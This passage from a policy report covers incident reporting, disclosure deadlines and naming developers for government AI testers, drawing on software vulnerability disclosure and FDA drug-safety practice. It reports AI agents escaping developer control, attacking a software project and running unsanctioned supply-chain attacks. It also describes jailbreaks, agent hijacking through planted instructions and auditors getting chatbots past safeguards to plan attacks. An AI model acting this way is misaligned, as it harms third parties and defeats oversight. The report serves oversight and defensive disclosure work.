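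Companies worry about this. The Frontier Model Forum's advice on reporting rules warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The concern about deadlines is weaker for the two state laws, because their forms require only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later.

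A more serious weakness is that the reporting periods mostly start when the developer discovers an incident. A company that takes two months to read its logs can still report on time. New York's rule is slightly stricter because a developer cannot gain time by delaying its formal decision that an incident occurred, but the period still starts only once the developer has learned the relevant facts.

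New York is only beginning to enforce its RAISE Act. The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, and the office that will oversee incident reports has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The law also has a narrower reach than California's. It covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

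### The SAFE proposal

Technology companies have proposed a voluntary scheme that would cover many of the incidents these laws miss. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations, published a draft of the scheme, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August 2026, the same day as AISI's report. People from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

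Members would have to report any incident in which an AI system enters or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses, and any system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a rule that fits the summer's incidents well. Under it, believing that an environment was simulated may explain an incident but does not remove the duty to report it. Irregular could not have kept quiet on the grounds that its agents mistook a real website for a fictional one.

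Under the draft, members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and notify customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours. They would send the exchange a confidential report within four business days and publish a preliminary report within 30 days, though Cybersecurity Dive notes that security, legal and investigative constraints could delay the public report. Members would then describe their repairs within 90 days.

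An Nvidia executive told Axios that the designers had modelled SAFE on NASA's confidential reporting system, and compared the software that records an agent's actions to a flight recorder. The confidential report resembles NASA's, but the preserved evidence and the factual report after 30 days are closer to the NTSB's methods. SAFE offers no legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details, so it lacks the promise of leniency that encourages pilots to report. Its designers are relying instead on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing threat information.

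SAFE does not bind anyone yet. The alliance published it as a request for comments and does not appear to have released a final version by early December 2026. When the draft came out, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance, although their models caused most of the known incidents. Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers", so a government tester would probably have no duty to report its own incidents.

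A government tester could still set itself similar deadlines. Those below are stricter than SAFE's because a public body that has caused an incident should be able to report it by phone in less than four business days. Most of them start when staff reasonably suspect an incident, so that the tester does not gain time by postponing a formal conclusion.

| Whom to tell | Time limit | When the clock starts |
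|---|---|---|
| Affected third parties | 24 hours, and sooner if they can still prevent harm | Staff identify them |
| The platform | 24 hours | Staff find that the agent was active there |
| The developer | 24 hours | Staff suspect that its model was involved |
| The cyber agency, and the police if necessary | The same day | Staff suspect that an agent has acted outside the test |
| Other testers with the same set-up | 72 hours | Staff find a fault that others may share |
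| Regulators | 72 hours | Staff have reason to believe that the incident falls within their remit |

The tester also needs a deadline for finding incidents. It could promise to search the logs of every run with internet access within two days of the run's end. Software can do the first search, but people should check a sample of the logs it doesn't flag, because Anthropic's automated search in July missed a whole batch of transcripts.

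### When to tell another government

An incident can easily cross borders. In July a British institute ran American companies' models, and a student in Texas spotted the attack. If the affected third party is abroad, the tester should warn it directly, as it would anyone at home, and ask its own national cyber agency to alert the agency in that country. If an agent reaches a foreign government's website, that government is the affected third party and should be among the first to hear about the incident.

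Deciding whether to tell a government is harder when nobody in its country has been harmed. Gomez and colleagues propose a test to decide whether an incident needs international coordination, justifies sharing information, or needs no international response. Governments would coordinate immediately, without waiting for proof of harm, if a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if somebody stole its weights, or if its developer lost control of it. The researchers took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

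For other incidents, the need for coordination depends mainly on whether the harm is severe and would take several countries to contain. A near miss justifies sharing information if it reveals a failure that could affect systems elsewhere. AISI's July incident did so, because other countries' institutes were likely to test the same models. The Hugging Face attack would probably have required coordination, since OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and stayed active for days.

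The researchers tried their test on ten incidents. The result was coordination for five, information sharing for two, and no response for three, including an alleged ricin poisoning plot that they classed as a near miss. A tester using the scheme should therefore treat "no response" as provisional and let staff override it.

Existing reporting laws do little to get information across national borders. California may pass reports to its legislature and governor, to state agencies and to the federal government, but the statute does not mention foreign governments. New York may send them to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign institute. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel, but only between American states.

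A foreign tester could also report as a member of the public, since both states accept public reports of critical safety incidents and neither section limits them to residents. But the offices can choose whether to review these reports, so AISI would do better to contact officials directly than to rely on the form. AISI could still publish its own account, because the states' confidentiality rules apply only to what their offices hold.

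Governments may also have reasons not to share. The White House officials who wanted new models kept from AISI in September may not have wanted to discuss those models' failures with it either. Testers should therefore agree in advance to exchange urgent warnings even when they are not sharing models. A warning that agents can escape through a particular piece of software is useful to a foreign tester and reveals almost nothing about the model that escaped.

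## Deciding when to publish: lessons from software vulnerabilities

After warning the people who can act, a tester still has to decide when to tell everyone else. If it publishes a safeguard weakness immediately, attackers can use it before the developer has a fix, but waiting until the developer is satisfied may delay publication indefinitely. People who find security flaws in ordinary software have faced this problem for decades. Most now use coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell whoever can fix the flaw, then tell the public on an agreed timetable.

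### How coordinated disclosure works

Someone who finds a flaw first reports it privately, with enough detail for the company that makes the software (the vendor) to reproduce it. A finder who needs help can go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center's staff try to verify the report and then contact the vendor. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack time.

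The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that it is accurate and writes a fix. The finder often tests the fix, because a first attempt may be incomplete or create a new flaw. Until the fix is ready, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret under an embargo. This group may include companies that distribute the software and need to prepare their own updates. The vendor then releases the fix, and the vendor or the finder publishes an account of the flaw so that users understand why they should install the fix. If attackers start using the flaw before the fix is released, the parties may publish early so that users can protect themselves.

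Organisations differ mainly in how long they wait before publishing a flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a deadline of 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days (Google Project Zero, 2019, updated July 2025). Its *90+30 policy* sets out the rules for flaws that attackers are already using.

| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
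|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| Extension | Negotiable, and likely if the fix means changing a standard or the core of an operating system | 14 days, if the vendor commits to a fix within them |
| Attackers already use the flaw | Earlier publication, case by case | 7 days, with a possible extension of 3 |
| The vendor fixes the flaw in time | Publication on the planned date or another agreed one | Details 30 days after the fix |
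| The vendor misses the deadline | Publication anyway | Publication anyway |

Project Zero added the 30-day delay in 2021 to give users time to install a fix, according to Willis (2021). In a 2020 trial, it had published on day 90 no matter how early the vendor fixed the flaw. CERT/CC's policy is to publish the vendor's statement with its own account, even if the vendor disputes its assessment.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing some facts much earlier. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline. It withholds the technical details until later. Willis (2025) explains that the announcement is mainly for companies that build the vendor's code into their own products. These companies cannot protect their customers until they adopt the fix, and may not know that one is coming. Willis argues that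 the announcement will not help attackers, because people already assume that complex software has flaws. He accepts that some vendors will get unwelcome attention for problems that only they can solve.

### Why fixed deadlines replaced open-ended waiting

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some vendors never produced one. These delays mattered because attackers often find the same flaws independently.

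CERT/CC's 45-day rule is older than Project Zero. CERT/CC (2000) introduced it in October of that year, in almost the same words it uses now. It also justifies having a deadline on the grounds that, without a responsible route to publication, finders often feel they have to publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

Microsoft criticized disclosure deadlines, arguing that a faster fix is not always a better one, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* treats this as a trade-off. A public body chooses how long to protect the vendor from publicity, knowing that its choice affects both the speed and the quality of the patch.

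Publishing an unfixed flaw can also leave some users worse off, but a simple calculation shows how a deadline may still protect users on average. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that attackers already know of a flaw when the finder reports it. With no deadline, the vendor takes 120 days to fix it, so users face an average of 0.1 × 120 = 12 days of exposure. With a 90-day deadline, the vendor fixes 95 per cent of flaws in 60 days, which means an average of 6 days of exposure. It fixes the other 5 per cent on day 104, two weeks after every attacker has read about them:

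Exposure from late fixes = 0.1 × 90 + 14 = 23 days

Average exposure = 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 23 ≈ 7 days

The deadline therefore cuts the average from 12 days to about 7. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on vendors working faster under a deadline and on late fixes arriving soon after publication.

Project Zero thinks missed deadlines do less harm than this, because its reports usually describe only one part of an attack. An attacker would need skill and time to build the rest, and anyone capable of that could probably have found another flaw.

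### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

In the best-known study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, to see whether vendors patched sooner once the public knew. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers suggested that vendors might communicate better with CERT/CC and value its analysis. This is encouraging for a government tester with technical expertise and established contacts.

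*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, plotted the raw data from 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. A likely reason is that finders keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix those first. Any estimate of the effect of disclosure therefore depends on adjusting properly for severity.

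The blog attempts this and concludes that vendors took about 35 per cent longer to patch privately reported flaws. But the coefficient it reports would normally mean that they patched those flaws sooner, so either it describes a variable the wrong way round or its conclusion should be reversed. Its model also fitted the data poorly. Arora and colleagues' estimate is more credible, but it concerns software from more than twenty years ago and measures the effect of disclosure, not of a deadline the vendor knows about in advance.

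Newer figures come mostly from organisations that set deadlines. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85 per cent of 154 Project Zero flaws within 90 days, and 95 per cent of those filed and fixed after 1 October 2014. The higher figure is weak evidence of improvement because it excludes the slowest repairs. Any flaw filed after that date and fixed by February took at most about four and a half months to fix.

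The long-run figures are more reliable. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day extension. Project Zero published the other 60 before users had a patch. The number of fixes made during the extension suggests that many vendors plan their work around the deadline.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list that accompanies its 2025 trial, has more recent data. By 3 November 2026, the deadline had passed for 46 of the flaws on that year's list. Vendors had fixed 37 of them on time and three within the following two weeks. Six remained unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so the team does list its employer's missed deadlines. The median repair took 42 days. The list cannot yet show whether early announcements get fixes to users faster, because for 46 of the 57 repaired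 flaws it gives "Unknown" as the date when a fix first reached a user's device.

None of this evidence compares similar flaws with and without a deadline. Project Zero saw one vendor respond 40 per cent faster over seven years, and the Zero Day Initiative, another disclosure programme, shortened its deadline from 180 to 120 days after its own data showed vendors speeding up. Better tools could partly explain why vendors got faster in both cases. Vendors may also have repaired some flaws sooner by delaying others. Project Zero says some vendors prioritise its reports over those with no deadline. A tester that sets deadlines will probably get faster repairs for its own findings, but cannot be sure that products become safer overall.

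### The PHP leak of October 2026

A disclosure deadline is of little use if the flaw becomes public before the deadline arrives. In 2024 an outside audit found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by some 70 per cent of websites. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that PHP's security team works by consensus and could not agree on a remedy, because each option might break other software. Work on a fix stalled repeatedly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server.

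On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that attackers could indeed use it. Calif had been auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, according to Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. OpenAI and two other security companies found the same flaw and a related one in their own audits. Fixing them became PHP's top priority, but the repair to the older flaw changed 390 files. PHP developers proposed the repair on 25 September and finished it on 18 October, according to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. The parties had agreed to publish on Thursday 22 October.

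On the Tuesday, screenshots of an anonymous post about the flaws spread. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP brought the release forward by a day but could not release the fix immediately because it was still preparing the packages. Early on Wednesday, Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance to prepare its own software, gave the fix to its customers. Attackers could then study the patch while everyone else was still waiting for the fix.

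Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks had justified breaking the embargo. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) disputed those reports and called the decision wrong. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dated the first attempts to 17 October. The PHP Foundation examined some of the attack code circulating on the Tuesday evening and found none that worked. Both accounts may be right, because the attempts may have failed. But the parties evidently had not agreed how much evidence of attacks would end the embargo.

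The leak also led to bad advice. Daubois, who is on PHP's security team, found that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details. The most popular stopgap protected against only one of the flaws, and none of the articles he read mentioned the preferred measure in the official advisory. PHP could have corrected this on the first day if it had been ready to publish the protective advice before the patch.

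Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, but Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the industry had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether security professionals had overreacted. An early leak does not always lead to disaster, but PHP's fix was nearly finished when this one happened, and a leak in August would have been much more dangerous.

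The developers released the fix 71 days after Calif's report. CERT/CC's usual deadline would have expired on the day they first proposed the fix, and Project Zero's nearly three weeks after the release. The case also gives AI testers a reason to hurry, because when several teams with AI tools find the same flaws within a few months, attackers with similar tools may find them too.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

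Attackers usually have to do more work before they can exploit a software flaw described in a report, but they may be able to use a published jailbreak as is. Project Zero's argument that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers therefore does not apply to published jailbreaks.

A safeguard weakness may also have no complete fix. A developer can block one prompt and find that a reworded version still works, or retrain the model and make it refuse harmless questions. In the earlier calculation, suppose that the 5 per cent of flaws that miss the deadline remain unfixed for a year. Publishing the method on day 90 gives every attacker 275 days to use it:

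With a deadline: 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × (9 + 275) ≈ 20 days

Without a deadline: 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 36.5 ≈ 13 days

The deadline now makes users less safe. But if the chance that attackers already know is 50 per cent instead of 10, the averages become about 45 days with a deadline and 66 without, so the deadline is better again. A tester should therefore consider how easily it found the weakness. If a junior employee found it in an afternoon, attackers probably have too.

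The tester can avoid much of this problem by publishing the finding on time and withholding the method. The developer still faces publicity if it does nothing, and attackers learn only that a weakness exists. Organizations that disclose software flaws sometimes give vendors more time when a product is hard to repair. CERT/CC does so for fundamental changes, and Project Zero waited 216 days before disclosing Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors. But Project Zero has extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases, so vendors have little reason to count on an exception.

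The parties also need to agree on what counts as a fix. A software vendor can usually show that a flaw is gone, but an AI developer that has blocked the tester's exact prompt may have achieved very little. The tester should attack the repaired model again, using new variants of the prompt and about as much effort as the first time, and publish the results. If the attack now takes ten hours instead of ten minutes, the report should say that the developer has made it harder but has not eliminated it.

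**Several developers may have the same weakness.** One company may fix it in a week while another needs months. If the tester waits for the slowest, the fastest company's customers learn nothing for months, and the slowest has no reason to hurry. If the tester publishes the method after the first fix, it endangers the other companies' customers. All the developers should therefore have the same deadline, and the tester should withhold the method until the last one has a fix. The tester should also tell as few people as possible. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches, and the Chainguard episode illustrates the risk.

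**Nobody can recall open weights once they are released.** PHP has a milder form of this problem, because it no longer updates versions older than 8.2, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. For open weights, an embargo can still give hospitals, software companies or public agencies time to prepare, but it should end once they are ready.

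**There is nothing to patch after an incident with victims.** After AISI's agent attacked a software project in July, the people affected needed a warning and GitHub had to remove accounts, neither of which took months. Developers and testers might need months to prevent a similar attack, but keeping the first one secret would not have protected anyone in the meantime. An embargo should last only as long as an announcement could make the damage worse, for example by leading attackers to a system that is still vulnerable.

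A dangerous capability is harder to announce safely than a safeguard weakness. Experts assume that every model has some jailbreak, so saying that a tester found one reveals little. But a capability report can show malicious users which model to try, so the tester can first brief the people responsible for defences, then publish a general description of the capability.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

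Some of these problems arise because AI developers have no shared way to receive reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Researchers reporting one flaw to several companies face different forms and rules at each.

Among the 12 reporting systems, one form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most forms had a field only for the model's name, or left other details to an open text box. Developers also need to know the model's version and whether the finder used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Nine of the systems allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports.

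The researchers built an open-source reporting form, also called FLARE-AI, to address this. Users first say what kind of problem they found, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. They can download a standard report or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. The form accepts reports of all kinds of flaws and incidents, including those without malicious intent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in its development, which should help because a standard form is useful only if companies read the reports.

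FLARE-AI deals more with where to send a report than when to publish it. The SAFE scheme sets a date for a public report but mainly covers agents that enter other people's systems. A government tester needs elements of both: a standard report that several developers can use and a deadline that applies to all of them. The tester should be careful with the option to send a report to everyone at once, giving the complete method only to developers whose models it knows to be vulnerable and a short description to the others.

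### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

Coordinated disclosure worked well when CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI early access in July 2025, and CAISI found two security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI described the results in September 2025.

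CAISI's engineers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report, and the public learned of them within about two months.

Several things made this easier than most AI cases will be. The flaws were partly ordinary software errors, which engineers could correct without retraining the model. OpenAI ran the product on its own servers, so it could protect every user at once without involving distributors or waiting for people to install an update. Only one company had to act, and the outcome reflected well on it. The case shows that a developer can voluntarily and quickly fix a serious flaw that a government tester reports. It is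 poor evidence of what would happen if the repair took a year or the developer denied there was a problem.

It also suggests that Project Zero's extra 30 days are often unnecessary for AI. Those days give users time to install a fix, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install. The tester can publish the finding on the day it confirms that the repair works, though it may still leave out the method if other companies' models are vulnerable.

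### A timetable for each kind of incident

The dates below are maximums, and the tester should publish sooner if it can. They assume that it has already given the private warnings.

| Incident | First public notice | Fuller report | When to publish sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test affects outsiders | 7 days after discovery | Facts within 30 days, causes within 90 | The tester cannot find all the victims |
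| The model behaves unexpectedly inside the test | None | De-identified lessons within 180 days | The same fault affects outsiders in another test |
| The tester finds a safeguard weakness | 7 days after the private report, without the method | When the tester confirms a fix, or on day 90 | Attackers use the weakness, or word leaks |
| The tester measures a dangerous capability | The day of release, or 30 days after the finding if people already use the model | 90 days after the finding, in general terms | Somebody tries to misuse the capability |

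AISI has shown that the deadlines for incidents affecting outsiders are realistic. It published a full report seven days after its July discovery and an analysis of the model's behaviour 87 days after the discovery. The seven-day notice should contain only what the tester saw itself, and the agreement with the developer should exempt the notice from the ten-day review. The developer can use that review to check the longer report. If investigators still don't know the cause after 90 days, they can publish what they have ruled out.

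A tester can wait longer to publicly report behaviour that stays inside the test because no outsider needs to act on it. Waiting six months also gives the tester time to pool several cases.

For a safeguard weakness, a 90-day deadline is more realistic than a 45-day one. Half the repairs on Project Zero's 2026 list took at least 42 days, and retraining a model may take longer than changing ordinary software. The tester can allow 14 more days if the developer commits to fixing the weakness in that time. Otherwise, the tester should publish the finding on day 90, say that the weakness remains, and withhold the method. If attackers are already exploiting the weakness, the deadline should be seven days, as it is at Project Zero, and the tester should immediately publish any advice that helps people protect themselves.

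When a tester finds a dangerous capability, the timetable for publishing depends on who can use the model. If the developer has not released the model, the tester has time to brief the people who prepare defences, but the public should know about the risk on the day the model becomes available. If the developer decides never to release it, the finding is still worth publishing, because another company may soon build a model with the same capability. Governments sometimes keep software flaws secret for their own use, and a tester should not let an embargo become an informal way to keep dangerous capabilities secret for the same purpose.

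The tester should draft a short public statement on the first day of any embargo and update it as the facts change. If word leaks, the tester can then publish an accurate account and useful advice within hours, even if the fix is not ready. The parties should also agree at the start what evidence of an attack would end the embargo and who will judge it, so that no party has to make that decision alone, as Chainguard had to.

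## Deciding whether to name the developer: lessons from drug safety

A tester that publishes an incident has to decide whether to name the model's developer, often before it knows how much the model and the test each contributed to the incident. If it names the developer immediately, customers may leave over what turns out to be a faulty prompt, but waiting for a full explanation denies those customers a warning they could have used. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has long experience of this problem, because a patient who falls ill after taking a drug might have fallen ill anyway.

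### How the FDA names products before it knows the cause

Doctors, patients and companies send the FDA reports of adverse events, meaning harm that followed the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients, but manufacturers must report the events they learn of, within 15 days if the event is serious and unexpected. In March 2026, the FDA launched a single system to replace its seven databases and said it had been processing about 6 million reports a year. It now publishes them in real time instead of every quarter.

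Anyone can search the reports by product, so a drug's name can appear beside a death that nobody has investigated. The FDA warns users that some reports are duplicates or incomplete, that the reports are unverified, and that a report does not show that the product caused the event. The reports also can't be used to calculate how often an event occurs, because they don't include the number of people who took the drug. Fifty reports about a drug with a million users may be less worrying than five about a drug with a thousand users.

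FDA staff regularly examine the database for patterns that suggest a serious risk. Drug regulators call such a pattern a safety signal, meaning evidence that a product may cause a harm. The agency publishes or acts on a signal before it has established the cause. In 2007, Congress ordered the agency to publish new signals every quarter. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that each entry gives the product, the suspected risk and, later, the agency's decision. The FDA stresses that listing a drug does not mean the agency has found that the drug carries the risk, or is suggesting that doctors stop prescribing it or patients stop taking it. The entry stays up until the agency finishes its evaluation and either acts or decides that no action is needed.

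The FDA's list for January to March 2022 shows how differently these cases can end. The agency listed Ocrevus, a multiple sclerosis drug, over a possible risk of a rare brain infection and strengthened the warnings on its label that August. It listed Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women, because children might take it by accident, then decided no action was needed. It also listed 15 cholesterol-lowering products, all statins, over a possible risk of a severe skin and organ reaction. More than two years later, it had changed the labels of three, all containing the same statin, and found no need to act on the other 12. The makers of those 12 had been on a public list all that time because their products were in the same drug class as the other three.

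### How often the early warnings held up

Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, traced all 603 signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413. It acted on 322 of them, or 78 per cent, almost always by changing the drug's label, and took no action on the other 91.

The FDA can change a label as a precaution, so it was not necessarily right 78 per cent of the time. The researchers looked for supporting evidence for a smaller group of signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant published research on 57 that the FDA had settled, but only 17 of those had at least one study that supported the agency's action. Sentinel, the FDA's own programme for checking suspected risks against health records, had assessed four signals and corroborated none. The researchers concluded that the agency either had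 evidence it had not published or needed to evaluate its signals more thoroughly.

A rough calculation shows why the difference between 78 and 30 per cent matters. Let p be the probability that a concern is justified, B the benefit of naming the product early if it is, and C the harm of doing so if it is not. Early naming is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)C

With p = 0.78, the benefit B only has to exceed about 0.28 times the harm. With p = 0.3, it has to exceed about 2.3 times the harm. For a drug that may kill people, B can be large enough to justify naming at either value of p. For an AI model that behaved strangely in a sealed test, B may be close to zero, since no customer would do anything differently.

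A government tester has an advantage over the FDA because it usually has a transcript showing that the event happened and which model was running. When AISI named Anthropic in August, there was hardly any doubt that a Mythos 5 agent had submitted malicious code to a stranger's project. It was far less certain whether Mythos 5 was more likely than other models to do this. A tester can name the developer when it reports an incident without claiming that the developer's model is more prone to such incidents than others.

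### Missing reports and sudden surges

The number of reports about a drug also depends on how willing people are to report. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and put the median share of unreported reactions at 94 per cent. A drug may therefore look safe because doctors have stopped paying attention to it.

Publicity can instead increase the number of reports about a drug. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the inactive ingredients of the tablets it sold in New Zealand. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years, but it received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, according to Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009) in *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare*. The active ingredient was the same, and tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets. The researchers attributed much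 of the surge to news coverage, which encouraged patients to blame the tablets for common symptoms.

Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, found that most of the FDA safety alerts they examined did little to increase reports. Researchers still treat report counts with caution. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, an October 2026 editorial, notes that a statistical signal reflects the reporting process as much as the drug, and recommends checking it against databases in other countries. *A realworld pharmacovigilance study of trazodone*, an analysis of FDA reports on an antidepressant, adds that people may overestimate a drug's risks when nobody knows how many patients take it.

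Counts of AI incidents can be distorted in the same ways. Once a tester names a model, other testers and journalists will probably look harder at it and find more incidents. A developer that searches its own records will also find more than one that doesn't. Anthropic found its fourth incident through this kind of diligence, which a count of known incidents per company would make look like a worse safety record. Testers should therefore publish how many runs they examined, and should not compare developers by adding up incidents from different sources.

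### When companies describe their own failures

A regulator can avoid naming a company by letting the company make the announcement itself. For decades, the FDA did this when it refused to approve a drug. It sent the company a "complete response letter" explaining the deficiencies, kept the letter confidential, and let the company decide how much to tell investors and the public.

Lurie and colleagues (2015), a team from the FDA, compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. For 18 per cent of the letters the company issued no press release, and for another 21 per cent it issued one that gave none of the agency's reasons. In seven of the letters the FDA reported higher death rates among patients who received the drug, but only one of the seven press releases mentioned this.

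In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of the letters, all for drugs it had later approved. In September it released 89 more, for pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. The second batch was the greater change, because a letter could have stayed secret for good if the company gave up on the drug, and another company developing a similar one could not have learned from it. Patients had lost little by not reading the original letters for approved drugs, since the companies had fixed the problems before approval.

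The FDA also kept millions of reports about medical devices out of public view. Under a program called alternative summary reporting, it let some manufacturers send summaries of familiar malfunctions to an internal database. This saved its staff from processing the same complaint thousands of times, but surgeons and researchers who searched the public database did not see these reports. Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that the public database had received 84 reports of injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while companies had sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports to the internal one. The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released 5.7 million reports, going back to 1999.

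The stapler makers' names were always public, but the full number of reports about their products was not. A surgeon who found 84 reports had more reason to feel reassured than one who found no database. A government tester could mislead people in the same way if it published one developer's failures and kept another's private, even if everything it published was true.

### Whom government testers have named

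In May 2024, AISI published its first test results, which covered five models from major developers under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow (AISI, 2024). All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers even when nobody tried to get round their safeguards. Two could complete short tasks as agents, such as simple software engineering, but a company choosing between the five had no way to know which two. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that it was also unclear whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

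AISI soon began naming developers. It published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 in December, both carried out with its American counterpart. In the first, the American institute reported that publicly available jailbreaks had defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. AISI again named two developers in its August 2026 incident report. On 28 September, it published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

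CAISI's most critical reports were about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In September 2025 it announced that DeepSeek's most secure model had complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the study. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI published the assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and in July it reported jointly with AISI that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking.

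In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, named the four AI products it had tested but gave the detailed results under the labels Platform A to Platform D. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, its staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring, and got each to produce a feasible plan for a serious attack in under 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the staff got past them with common techniques.

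Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO assigned both the letters and the scenarios at random. Two chatbots planned a bombing and the other two planned an attack on the electrical grid, so readers could not have ranked them fairly even if they had known which chatbot each letter stood for. Using letters also avoids telling a would-be attacker which chatbot was most helpful for which purpose. Because all four failed, naming the group did not cast suspicion on an innocent company.

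| Finding | How the developer appeared | Did the tester depend on its goodwill? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, May 2024: weak safeguards in five models | Colour names | Yes, for access to later models |
| American and British institutes, November 2024: jailbreaks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Named | Yes |
| CAISI, 2025: flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Named after the repair, with most details coming from OpenAI | Yes |
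| CAISI, 2025 and 2026: weaknesses of DeepSeek models | Named | No |
| AISI, August 2026: attack on a software project | Named | Yes |
| AISI, September 2026: simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra | Named | Yes |
| GAO, November 2026: attack plans from four chatbots | Named as a group, with individual results under letters | No |

### Whether testers spare the companies they need

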